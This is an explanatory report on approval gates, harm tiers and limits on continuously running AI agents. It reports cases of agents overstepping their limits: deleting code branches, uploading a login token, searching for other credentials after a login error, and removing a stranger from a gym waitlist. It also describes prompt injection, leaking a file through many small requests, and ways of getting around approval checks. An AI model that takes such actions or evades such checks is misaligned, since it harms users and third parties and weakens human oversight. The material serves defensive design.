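# Approval requirements and limits on continuous running for AI agents, scaled to potential impact

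## What approval gates and standing loops are

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools, such as a command-line shell, a web browser or a payment system. An agent can delete someone's files, while a chatbot can only give bad advice about deleting them, so people who build and run agents often install approval gates. At an approval gate, software holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer (a second model that takes the person's place) allows it. Stopping at every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so a designer can use step-up approval, which lets harmless actions through and requires stricter approval as the possible harm rises.

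A standing loop is an agent that continues or restarts without a new human request each time. For example, a timer or an incoming event might start the agent, which acts, stops, and runs again when the timer next goes off. A gate checks the loop's actions one at a time, so it doesn't limit how long the loop runs or how much it does in total.

### The cycle inside an agent, and where the gate goes

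A language model on its own only produces text. Surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own instructions and a list of the tools available.
2. The model responds either with a message for the user or with a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools.
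3. The harness executes the tool call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model might first respond with a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again, so the model can write the edit. Control returns to the user only at the end, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation so far, so the model may later receive only a condensed form of a restriction the user typed at the start.

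An approval gate goes between steps 2 and 3, when the model has written out the exact command but nothing has happened yet. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user at this point before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Developers who build on the same software can supply their own function, which Anthropic says runs when nothing earlier in the permission flow has approved the tool. The function can show a person the proposed input and return a yes or a no. The software also has a mode that never prompts and instead denies any call that hasn't already been approved, according to Anthropic's documentation.

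A refusal need not end the run. In Claude Code's auto mode, where an automated reviewer approves or refuses actions, the agent receives the refusal as if it were the tool's output, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user how to proceed. In an unattended run, where no one is available to answer, it terminates the process.

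A rule written in the prompt differs from a gate because it relies on the model to follow it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, keeps its behavioural limits in a text file called SOUL.md and inserts that text into every prompt. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examined the source code as of early March 2026 and pointed out that these limits hold only as far as the model interprets them correctly. A well-made malicious instruction can get the model to ignore them. Ge proposes a hard-coded check when the agent calls a tool, which would be a gate. A control still covers only the tools that pass through it. The Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, applies to Codex's own shell tool, but according to Bolin, tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

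### From one task to a standing loop

The same cycle can run under very different levels of supervision. In a single supervised task, a person makes a request, stays nearby, answers the approval prompts and reads the result. A long task also starts from one request, but it may run through hundreds of tool calls while the person is at lunch. Both kinds of task end when the model reports that it has finished, but a standing loop has no such end point.

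OpenClaw's "heartbeat" is a clear example of a standing loop. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software starts an agent turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour under one way of logging in to Anthropic's models. It does this day and night unless the user restricts the hours. A single decision to leave the feature on can therefore lead to as many as 48 turns a day, or 336 a week. The default prompt is an instruction to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The sample checklist starts with a scan of the inbox for anything urgent. If the file is missing, the turn still runs and the model decides what to do.

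The software sends the heartbeat prompt word for word as the user's message, so a reviewer who searches the record for the user's consent will find a message in the user's place that no user wrote that day. Anthropic had the same problem with subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. Inside the subagent, the parent agent's instruction takes the user's place, so every task looks fully authorised.

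The checklist is an ordinary file that the agent can edit when the user asks. OpenClaw also suggests a prompt line that lets the agent replace a stale checklist on its own initiative, which means the agent can write its own standing instructions. The user may not notice much of this, because by default the heartbeat sends no messages to outside channels and the chat history hides its prompts and all-clear replies (though the underlying transcript can still contain them).

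A newer version of the documentation adds a time limit, under which OpenClaw aborts a heartbeat turn after at most 600 seconds unless the user configures something else. This is a sensible limit on one turn, but 48 turns of ten minutes each still add up to eight hours a day, and the settings include no end date for the loop. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents a similar feature, with the example of an agent that checks every 15 minutes whether a software test has finished. With this feature, routine turns can be silent, while approval prompts and failures stay visible.

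### Where "step-up" comes from

Computer security had to deal with long-lived permissions well before AI agents existed. For example, a person might log in to an online shop in the morning and stay logged in all day. That login is enough for browsing, but the shop may require proof that the same person is still at the keyboard before it accepts an expensive order.

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) standardized this practice. OAuth is a widely used protocol that gives a program limited access to a user's account, which the program proves with an access token. The paper's opening example is a shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain threshold. When the program sends a request with its token, the server checks how and when the user last logged in against what the request requires. If the login was too weak or too old,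 the server refuses the request and returns an error specifying what is missing. The program then sends the user to a login page, the user proves their identity again, and the program repeats the request with a new token.

The standard can require the user to have logged in within the last five seconds. A program can renew its token without the user, but renewal does not meet this requirement because it leaves the recorded login time unchanged. That time resets only when the user answers a prompt.

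Several assumptions behind this exchange fail when the requester is an agent. A login check confirms who is at the keyboard, but an agent usually holds valid credentials from a user who logged in properly, and the doubt is whether that user wants this particular deletion or payment. Asking for the password again confirms that the user is present, not that they have read the command, so step-up approval for agents has to show the reviewer the action itself. The reviewer also has less context. Someone buying a television knows why the shop is asking for a password again, but someone whose agent has already made two hundred tool calls that day may have no idea why it now proposes to alter a database.

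There may also be nobody available to give approval. Bertocci and Campbell warn that servers can impose requirements users are unable to meet. For a shop this is a configuration error, but it is normal for a standing loop running at three in the morning, so the designer has to decide beforehand what happens when no valid approval arrives. A system that fails closed refuses the action in that case.

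The standard lets a program keep its old, weaker token for routine calls after a step-up and use the stronger one only where the server demands it. Bertocci and Campbell suggest this to spare users repeated prompts. With agents, this also improves safety, because permission for one deletion does not become permission for the next. The standard does not specify how a server decides that a request needs more than the usual proof, and for agents that decision is a large part of the work.

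### Why an agent may take a harmful action

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons. The one they document best is overeager behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. Their internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to the structure of a production database. In another case, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. No one had attacked these systems. Such actions are hard to catch because each step looks like ordinary problem-solving.

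An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges an action's blast radius, meaning how many people, records or systems the action can affect if it is wrong. For example, the agent might treat a shared resource as a test resource. In a related log entry, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

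In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. A heartbeat that scans an inbox every half hour is exposed to this all day, since anyone can send an email. The last reason on the list is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, but that claim deserves some caution because Anthropic was judging its own models.

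These cases come from one company's log, so they show that such actions happen but not how often. They do help in designing a gate. Blocking the action is right whatever the reason behind it, so the reviewer does not have to work out the reason. The agent's own account of what it is doing deserves less trust than the command, because an overeager agent will give a reasonable-sounding account and a hijacked one may give a false one.

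### An early statement, and autonomy as a design choice

In 2023, when agents could do far less, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, which proposed both approval requirements and limits on continuous running. The paper describes a hypothetical assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Requiring the user's explicit approval would have prevented the purchase. The paper recommends this for decisions too important to get wrong even occasionally, such as large irreversible payments. For agents that run unintentionally long without supervision, it proposes that the agent periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises it.

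Shavit and colleagues also warned that a user who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly, a problem now called approval fatigue, and that an agent might get around a ban by persuading someone over email to take the forbidden action. They advised that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval first. They left open how a designer should determine which interactions need approval, and asked whether the answer should depend on the model's measured reliability at the task.

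One tempting answer is that better models need fewer gates. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, takes issue with the assumption underneath. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats this as a decision that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. An agent that can only use a calculator may run continuously in the background with no supervision, and so have high autonomy and very little power to do anything. An agent with many tools may have to consult its user before each action. The essay takes one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, and describes how it would handle the same research request at five levels:

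| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Planning and all important decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Power to edit the work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for direction | Power to pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Power to approve or reject |
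| 5 | Observer | Plans and executes everything | Activity logs and an emergency off switch |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that autonomy is not completely separate from capability, which influences it. The essay also warns that if an agent needs only a single easy approval to cause a dangerous result, the risk at level 4 is similar to that at level 5, where there is no approver. Reclassifying a system from level 5 to level 4 therefore achieves little unless the approver is likely to refuse when they should.

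The levels describe the user's role and barely cover duration, so a standing loop can occupy two of them at once. If OpenClaw's heartbeat had a gate on payments, its user would be an approver of payments but only an observer of the schedule, with an off switch, because nobody would approve the next heartbeat. The designer of such a system has to decide what each action may do without approval and how long the agent may continue without renewed permission. For the first decision, the designer needs a way to sort actions into impact tiers, classes that share a level of possible harm and therefore an approval rule. The second requires expiry dates and budgets on the loop itself, because rating single actions can't determine how long the agent may run.

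## Rating how much harm an action could do

Rating harm starts with a list of everything the agent can do. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its technical standard for government AI, advises agencies to list the tools and resources their agents will use, specify how agents may use each tool, and maintain approvals for the high-impact ones. The list should include each operation separately, even when a file store counts as one tool, because reading, renaming, sharing and deleting a file have very different consequences. A command-line shell is harder to rate, since nobody can list every command it accepts. A cautious designer can rate the shell by the most harmful thing it could do with its credentials, then give lower ratings to particular commands.

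### Five questions about each action

For each operation, the designer asks what would follow if the agent did it wrongly.

| Question | Lower rating | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Someone can restore the earlier state quickly | Nobody can, or only at great cost |
| How large is the blast radius? | One record | Thousands of records, or a system that others rely on |
| How sensitive is the data? | Public or routine | Passwords, health or financial details |
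| Where does the result go? | It stays inside the organisation | It reaches an outside party or the public |
| Did the user ask for it? | The user named this action and its target | The agent inferred it, or found the instruction in a file |

Reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the kind of action. *POLAR* (2026) proposes a check that runs before each tool call. Its developers list by hand which operations undo which others, and the software searches for steps that would reverse the proposed call given the actual state. Deleting a file could get a low rating if a copy exists and a high one if not. *POLAR* acknowledges that the developers can get this list wrong.

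An action that only reads data can still be risky if the data is sensitive. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) puts ordinary read-only calls in the lowest of four tiers. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts access to sensitive data in the middle of five tiers. The stricter rating seems right for an agent that also reads email or web pages, because an attacker who wants to steal a password through the agent needs the agent to read the password first.

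The hardest thing for software to determine is whether the user asked for the action. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a check that compares values such as a destination with what the user intended. It can block an address that comes from a trusted source but is unrelated to the request. The check also stopped a lot of legitimate work when it couldn't trace or resolve a destination. Without a way to ask for confirmation, 46.7% of harmless tasks succeeded, compared with 93.3% with one. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers gave the software the user's true intent and ran their main tests on synthetic tasks.

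The most worrying of the five answers should set an action's tier, because an average can hide it, unless the designer can write down a reason why not. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) takes the same approach to whole agents, which it rates on a range of dimensions. Its hypothetical tool-using agent averages only 2.08, but it scores 3 for the systems it can reach and 3 for the routes by which data can leave, and those two scores put it in the high-risk tier.

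### Why the tool's name is not enough

Younesi rates each call by both the tool and the values the agent passes to it, because the same tool can do more or less harm depending on those values. For example, using an upload tool to send a report to the company's private store is routine, but sending the same report to a public folder is a leak. In Younesi's scheme, adding a private calendar event is a low-impact change, rescheduling a meeting and notifying everyone invited is one tier higher, and deleting a recurring event is in the top tier.

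How much harm an action could do also depends on the account it uses. Bahidika (2026) points out in *Agentic Accountability* that an email might need no approval in a test environment but explicit approval when sent from an executive's account.

A tool's name can also be a poor guide to its risk. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses keywords to sort 968 tools into low, medium and high risk. It rates a tool called "run-code" medium and one called "python_exec" high, although both names suggest that the tool runs code. The paper describes its scheme as heuristic, and approval decisions need a more reliable basis.

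Labels from the tool's publisher don't solve this. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, publishers can label a tool with hints about whether it changes or destroys anything. Younesi treats these hints as untrusted and combines them with a local policy, which is sensible because the publisher of a malicious tool could label it read-only.

Rating tools by their names and descriptions still works as a first pass. Li and colleagues rated 6,108 tools this way to decide which ones software should offer an agent, and they leave judging individual calls to later safeguards.

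### How the published schemes compare

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, advice from Amazon's cloud computing business to developers, sorts agent actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent takes them on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk, and the agent goes ahead while an operator stays informed. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and the agent needs a person's approval before taking them. AWS warns that uniform oversight either slows routine work too much or lets a serious decision through without proper review. It also advises developers to enforce the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, because documentation alone doesn't block any actions.

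Bahidika adds a "forbid" tier for actions that an agent should never take on its own authority, such as changing its own oversight settings. This is useful because an agent that could edit its own ratings could lower the rating of every other action.

| Scheme | What it rates | Lowest tier | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Actions | Autonomous: low-risk and reversible | Notify: medium-risk | Approve: high-risk or irreversible |
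| Bahidika | Actions | Auto: low stakes, reversible | Notify: medium stakes. Approve: high stakes or hard to reverse | Forbid: catastrophic or irreversible |
| Younesi | Calls, with their values | Read-only | Reversible, low-impact changes, then changes that outsiders can see or that involve money or privacy | Destructive or hard to reverse |
| Li and colleagues | Tools | Read-only, nothing sensitive | Minor reversible actions, then sensitive data or lasting changes | Irreversible actions or security controls, then large-scale harm |

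The schemes agree on the extremes and differ on ordinary cases such as email. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, so AWS's wording, read literally, requires approval for every one. Younesi puts an email to an outside recipient one tier below the top. Bahidika puts "non-critical emails" in the notify category and external communications on the user's behalf in the approve category, so a reply to a customer could fit either. A designer has to settle such cases with examples from their own system.

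More tiers would not necessarily help. Huang and Zhou (2026) warn in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that an overly coarse classification blocks safe actions, while an overly fine one becomes a burden to maintain.

There is little evidence that any of these schemes prevents harm. Younesi calls the tiers a research annotation, not a security standard. Bahidika applied the four-tier scheme to 177 past incidents from a public database and counted 41 that caused tangible harm. According to the paper, the forbid tier would have covered 26 of them. But Bahidika assigned tiers by the severity of the outcome, which a designer rating a planned action doesn't know yet. Bahidika also rated the other 15 incidents as notify, although the paper's rubric puts every severe outcome in the top tier.

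### Which rule applies first

Once actions have ratings, software has to apply them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, found two approaches among existing products. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, estimates the risk of an action and prompts the user only if the risk is above a threshold. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI let the user write rules that allow or deny actions. An estimate can cover commands that nobody thought to list, but a written rule is easier to check beforehand.

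Huang and Zhou recommend this order for written rules:

1. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally.
2. Allow rules let low-risk actions through without a prompt.
3. A person decides everything that remains.

With this order, an action the designer forgot goes to a person. Deny rules come before allow rules so that a broad allow rule can't override them. The final step matters because deny rules are easy to get around by accident. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, gives an example rule in its agent documentation that blocks shell commands matching "rm*-rf*", a common way to delete a whole folder. The same deletion written as "rm -r -f" doesn't match the pattern.

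Products also differ in when they check rules that ask for confirmation. Docker's software checks deny rules, then allow, then ask, while Anthropic documents the order for Claude Code as deny, then ask, then allow. A designer might allow every command that starts with "git" but add an ask rule for "git push", which sends code to a shared server. Claude Code would prompt the user before a push, but Docker's software would apply the allow rule first and let the push through. A designer who copies rules from one product to another could lose an approval gate without noticing.

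### What the security agencies ask for

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also calls for human approval before any high-impact action. This requirement matters even for agents with low-risk jobs, because an agent can stray from its task, and the agencies want controls that stop it from moving into higher-risk activities by itself.

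The agencies say that the system's designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. Telling the agent to "ask if you are unsure" therefore isn't enough, because the agent would decide when to ask.

The guidance never defines "high-impact". Its examples of actions where an error would have serious consequences are system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records, and it calls for human review of any request to delete logs. Network egress is so broad that it could cover an ordinary web search. The agencies recommend agreement among several agents for moderate stakes, plus human approval for high stakes, but they don't say where moderate stakes end and high stakes begin. One company could require approval for refunds above $100 and another for refunds above $10,000, and both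 could claim to follow the guidance.

The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is best rated separately, because a prompt injection can make a rare action likely at any moment. A result from Younesi is consistent with this. The software in that study predicts which of a small model's tool calls will fail, so that a stronger model can take over. Removing the risk features from its inputs raised its score from 0.829 to 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only 52 test tasks, the gain could be noise, but it would make sense if a tier measures how much harm a mistake would do and is a poor guide to how likely one is.

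A user's request for an action should lower the action's harm rating only if the user has the authority to make that request. In one scenario in the guidance, someone outside the privileged IT group tells an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

An incident in August 2026 showed how hard it is to recognise a low-risk task. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted timeframe. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day, 11 August, by repeating the advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly where third-party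 services or other users are involved.

Booking a gym class sounds harmless, so rating the task as a whole would have missed the problem. Rating each action would have flagged the removal, because it affected a stranger and the agent couldn't undo it. The user's approval would not have been enough, since the user can't consent on behalf of another customer.

### A worked example: the customer-support agent

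The example is a hypothetical online shop whose agent answers customers' messages. Its amounts and limits are also invented. The ratings use AWS's three tiers plus Bahidika's forbid tier.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Blast radius | Data and destination | Did the customer ask? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one order | Nothing changes | One customer | Personal, stays inside | Yes | Autonomous |
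| Draft a reply | Yes, by deleting the draft | Nobody yet | Personal, stays inside | Yes | Autonomous |
| Send the reply | No | One customer | Personal, goes outside | Yes | Approve, or notify with a delay |
| Refund $40 | Not reliably, but the shop can absorb the loss | One payment | Financial, goes outside | Yes | Notify |
| Refund $10,000 | Not reliably, and the loss is serious | One large payment | Financial, goes outside | Yes | Approve |
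| Delete 5,000 records | No, without a backup | 5,000 customers | Personal, stays inside | No | Forbid |

If the software holds each email for ten minutes and lets an employee cancel it, sending the reply becomes easier to undo, which justifies a notify rating. Without the delay, the employee would get the notification after the email had gone out.

A $40 refund and a $10,000 refund use the same tool and differ only in the amount. The shop can't count on getting either payment back, but it can decide beforehand to accept an occasional mistaken $40 refund. A customer's request does little to justify a payment, because anyone can write in and demand $10,000. It shows the agent what the customer wants, but the authority to pay comes from the shop.

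A rule can check the amount directly. An example policy from AWS lets an account called "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. AWS's policy language denies any request that no rule permits. With this rule alone, the $10,000 refund would fail instead of going to a person, so the shop would have to build a separate route for approval.

A backup can lower the rating of the deletion. If the shop has tested that it can restore all 5,000 records, the deletion could move from forbid to approve. It shouldn't move further, because restoring the records takes time and the backup may lack that morning's orders. Deleting a single record could drop to notify if the software only hides the record and keeps it recoverable for a month. Bahidika recommends such "soft deletes" for this reason. A backup shouldn't lower the rating if the agent's credentials can delete it too, and it doesn't reduce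 the harm from data that has already left the company.

A support agent has no reason to delete 5,000 records, so the simplest solution is to leave bulk deletion out of its tools.

### Small actions that add up

Suppose the agent makes 250 refunds of $40 in one day. It has paid out $10,000 without approval, though a single refund of that amount would need it. Each rating was correct but covered only one refund.

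A daily limit fixes this problem. If the shop sets the limit at $400, the agent can issue ten $40 refunds on its own, and the eleventh goes to a person for approval. The rating of a $40 refund then depends on how much the agent has already refunded that day. A separate limit for each customer would catch someone who asks for the same refund repeatedly.

The quota also needs a rule for what to count. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for authorisation rules that keep track of earlier calls. It deducts from the quota for every attempt it admits, even if the outcome is unknown. This is safer for refunds, because a payment request that times out may still have gone through, but failed attempts also use up the quota. *Agenra*'s formal results assume one call at a time, so a shop that runs several agents at once needs to reserve the amount before each call. Otherwise, two agents could both spend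 the last $40.

Totals are harder to define when the harm isn't financial. Bahidika uses the term "tier laundering" for a series of low-rated actions that together produce a high-rated result. In the paper's example, an agent reads a file of credentials and then sends 25 small web requests, each carrying a piece of the file. Each step might pass without approval, but together they leak the whole file.

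Bahidika's proposed remedy keeps running counts of the changes, outside contacts and sensitive reads in each session, and compares the most recent actions with known patterns. When a count passes its threshold or the recent actions match a pattern, the next action gets a higher rating. Bahidika did not test this proposal. Because the counts cover a single session, an agent could stay under every threshold by spreading its actions over several sessions. This is a particular concern for a standing loop that starts a new session each time it runs.

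### When raters disagree

People using the same criteria can still reach different ratings. Li and colleagues had three AI models rate every tool, and a human auditor who later checked a sample matched the final rating exactly only 60% of the time. Their procedure for settling differences among the models is easy to copy. If all three ratings agree, the rating stands. If the highest and lowest differ by one level, the middle rating applies, and if they differ by two or more, the researchers review the case.

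The middle rating is reasonable for a dataset, but a designer of approval gates may prefer the highest. If two raters choose "notify" and one chooses "approve", using the middle rating lets the action proceed without approval, even though the third rater may have noticed something the others missed.

The larger disagreements between the auditor and the final ratings mainly involved tools whose descriptions were vague about access to personal, financial or health data. The auditor rated these tools more strictly. A more specific description can settle many of these cases. "Reads customer data" could mean one delivery address or the entire customer database, and raters need to know which to agree on a tier.

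## Matching the approval to the rating

A rating has no effect until software attaches an approval rule to it. The rules range from allowing the action to refusing it whatever the user says, and the stricter ones generally take more of people's time.

### Six rules, from weakest to strictest

| Approval rule | Suits | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and log | Reading routine data, and small changes that someone can reverse | Almost none |
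| Notify, with time to cancel | Medium-impact actions that the software can hold back for a while | The length of the cancellation window |
| One person's approval | High-impact actions within that person's authority | Until the person sees the request and decides |
| Approval with fresh proof of identity | Large payments and changes to access rights | The same, plus a fingerprint or PIN |
| Two independent approvers | Actions that could seriously harm many people | Until the slower approver answers |
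| Refusal, whatever the user says | Actions the agent has no good reason to take | No wait, but a person has to do any legitimate work another way |

Logging alone doesn't prevent mistakes, so it suits those that the organisation can accept or reverse. A cancellation window helps only if somebody reads the notification before the window closes. At three in the morning, a ten-minute window on an email offers no more protection than a log. A standing loop could hold its emails until someone is at work, or ask for approval instead.

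Once an action needs approval, nearly all the delay comes from people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that took 3.5 milliseconds to hold a call, excluding network delays. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers reviewing agents' requests took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to decide, depending on the interface. Neither measurement includes the hours a request may sit unread.

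European payment rules limit a payer's proof of identity to one payment by tying the approval code to the amount and the payee, both of which the payer must see. Changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents by using a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on the approver's phone. The phone signs a code derived from the exact action, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature later. But the phone doesn't display what it signs, so the approver still relies on the approval page to show the action accurately.

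The separate phone made no measurable difference in the simulations compared with a trustworthy prompt on the agent's own computer. This is because the simulated attackers never controlled that computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help. Fresh proof of identity is therefore worth requiring when someone else might control the approver's computer, or when the organisation needs evidence of who approved what.

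A second approver adds little if they trust the first one's decision without checking it. Each approver should get the request separately and decide before seeing the other's answer, and neither should be the person who asked for the action. Outright refusal is stricter because the user has no way to approve the action. This protects the organisation when an attacker has tricked the user, or when the user never had the authority to approve the action.

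Existing products and guides use different parts of this range. Cursor's administrator settings can allow an action, warn about it, require a step-up or deny it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends autonomous, single-reviewer and multi-reviewer tiers, with no notification tier. It calls for one reviewer even on low-risk data changes, and for stricter approval on payments, deletions and external communications. AWS's reliability guidance includes a notification tier, so a company that follows both AWS guides has to decide which one applies to an action such as a $40 refund.

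OpenAI used an early three-part scheme in Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, declined some high-risk tasks, and required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email. This supervised mode doesn't fit neatly among the six rules because the user watches a whole stretch of work instead of approving one action. It takes up the user's time for as long as the agent is on the site, and it can't be used in unattended runs.

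### One approval from request to execution

Suppose the support agent at the hypothetical shop wants to issue a $10,000 refund, which needs one employee's approval.

1. The agent submits a tool call that specifies the order, the account and the amount. It may add an explanation.
2. Separate software sees that the refund needs approval and stores the complete call. The agent receives a reference number and no money moves.
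3. The software notifies an employee who has authority over refunds of that size. It builds the approval page from the stored call, and labels the agent's explanation as unverified if it shows it at all.
4. The employee approves or rejects the refund.
5. After an approval, the software confirms that it came from the right person, matches the stored call, and is neither expired nor used. It marks the approval as used and executes the stored call.

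*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar process for business software. The system stores details of the pending action, including the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. The agent can do other work while it waits for approval. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on to the user.

The third step depends on identifying the right person. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, and the agent never asked its owner.

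### Why an approval should be exact, short-lived and usable once

An approval for "a refund" would let the agent change the account or the amount after the employee approved it. Binding the approval to the exact parameters prevents this. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built first converts the call to a standard form, because the same file or address can have several spellings. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the call changes. The approver's phone signs a message containing that hash, the approval's reference number and a random number that prevents reuse. If the agent resubmits the call with different parameters, the hashes don't match and the gateway doesn't execute the call.

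In the scripted tests, attacks that changed or reused an approved action always worked against approvals without binding and never against the full design. All the approvers were simulated, so the results are evidence about the software, not about how carefully employees read approval requests.

Developers can't assume that their tools already do this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits for building agents and could measure whether the approval was bound to the action in eight approval mechanisms. Three mechanisms bound it, and one did so partially. In the other four, something outside the approval, such as an edited message history, could change what the software executed. The audit tested each toolkit's documented approval feature, and a careful team could fix several of the weaknesses in its own code.

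Some systems also let the approver edit an action before allowing it, such as by reducing the refund to $1,000. The approval must then cover the edited call, and the software must discard the original.

Approvals need to expire because circumstances change. A customer who was due a refund on Monday may have recovered the money through their bank by Friday. A designer should set separate limits on how long a request can wait for an answer and how long an approval remains valid. A request might reasonably wait all weekend for the right manager. Once the manager approves it, the software can usually act within seconds, so an approval that lasts for days has little purpose.

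Making each approval single-use prevents an agent from paying the customer twice on one approval. In *Agenra*, a reviewer can permit one message with a specific body and recipient, and the software uses up the permit before it calls the tool. The permit stays used even if the tool fails, so a retry needs a new approval, which gives someone a chance to check whether the first attempt went through. Failed attempts also count towards the quota.

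Restoring an agent's run to an earlier saved state can make a used approval valid again. In the toolkit audit, five of the mechanisms executed an approved action twice after someone restored the run, because the restore also erased the record that the approval had been used. Keeping that record separately, where the agent's run can't rewind it, would avoid this.

An "always allow" button deliberately turns a single-use approval into a standing one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that this is the most common way for products to reduce prompts, and that each click permanently expands what the agent can do without asking. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each one covers a specific command, parameter pattern or resource. High-risk actions should either be ineligible or require reconfirmation at set intervals, and someone must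 be able to revoke the approval. Under these conditions, an agent could have standing permission to send the weekly report to one named manager, but not blanket permission to send email.

### When nobody answers

An approval system should fail closed, blocking an action until someone approves it. Otherwise, an agent could proceed without approval whenever a reviewer was on holiday or missed a notification. AWS advises developers to set a time limit on each request and, if it expires, either pass the request to a second reviewer or to management, or fall back on a safe default, which is typically to block the operation. The second reviewer needs the same authority as the first, because otherwise an agent could get a weaker review by making its request when the first reviewer is away.

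AWS Step Functions runs a process as a series of steps. To request approval, the process issues a token and pauses. A separate application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with a yes or a no. The application holds the credentials needed to return the token, so reviewers don't need direct access to the underlying system. AWS also recommends storing the full context of the decision before notifying anyone, and recording who answered, when the notification went out and when the answer came back.

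On AWS's AgentCore service, an agent that halts its own program to wait for a reviewer can stop answering the platform's health checks. If the checks go unanswered for 15 minutes, the platform ends the session. AWS therefore tells developers to run the wait separately.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes durable approvals, in which the platform saves the paused task and can keep it for months without keeping the agent running. In one example, an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval. Another example schedules a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours. These are sample settings, not measurements of how long people take, but they show that waiting for approval can delay a task for far longer than it takes someone to read the request.

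After the wait for approval, a developer's code should check that an approval came back before it continues, and the developer should test this check by letting a request expire. Cloudflare's example for timeouts includes the check and stops with an error if no approval came back, but its shortest example goes straight from the wait to processing the expense.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, holds actions for approval by default. Administrators can allow automatic execution for listed tools during a limited period. Outside those limits, the server must save the action as a draft and return a reason code, such as one showing that the period has expired. Someone can approve the draft later, so the task is delayed but not lost.

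### Why the gate belongs outside the model

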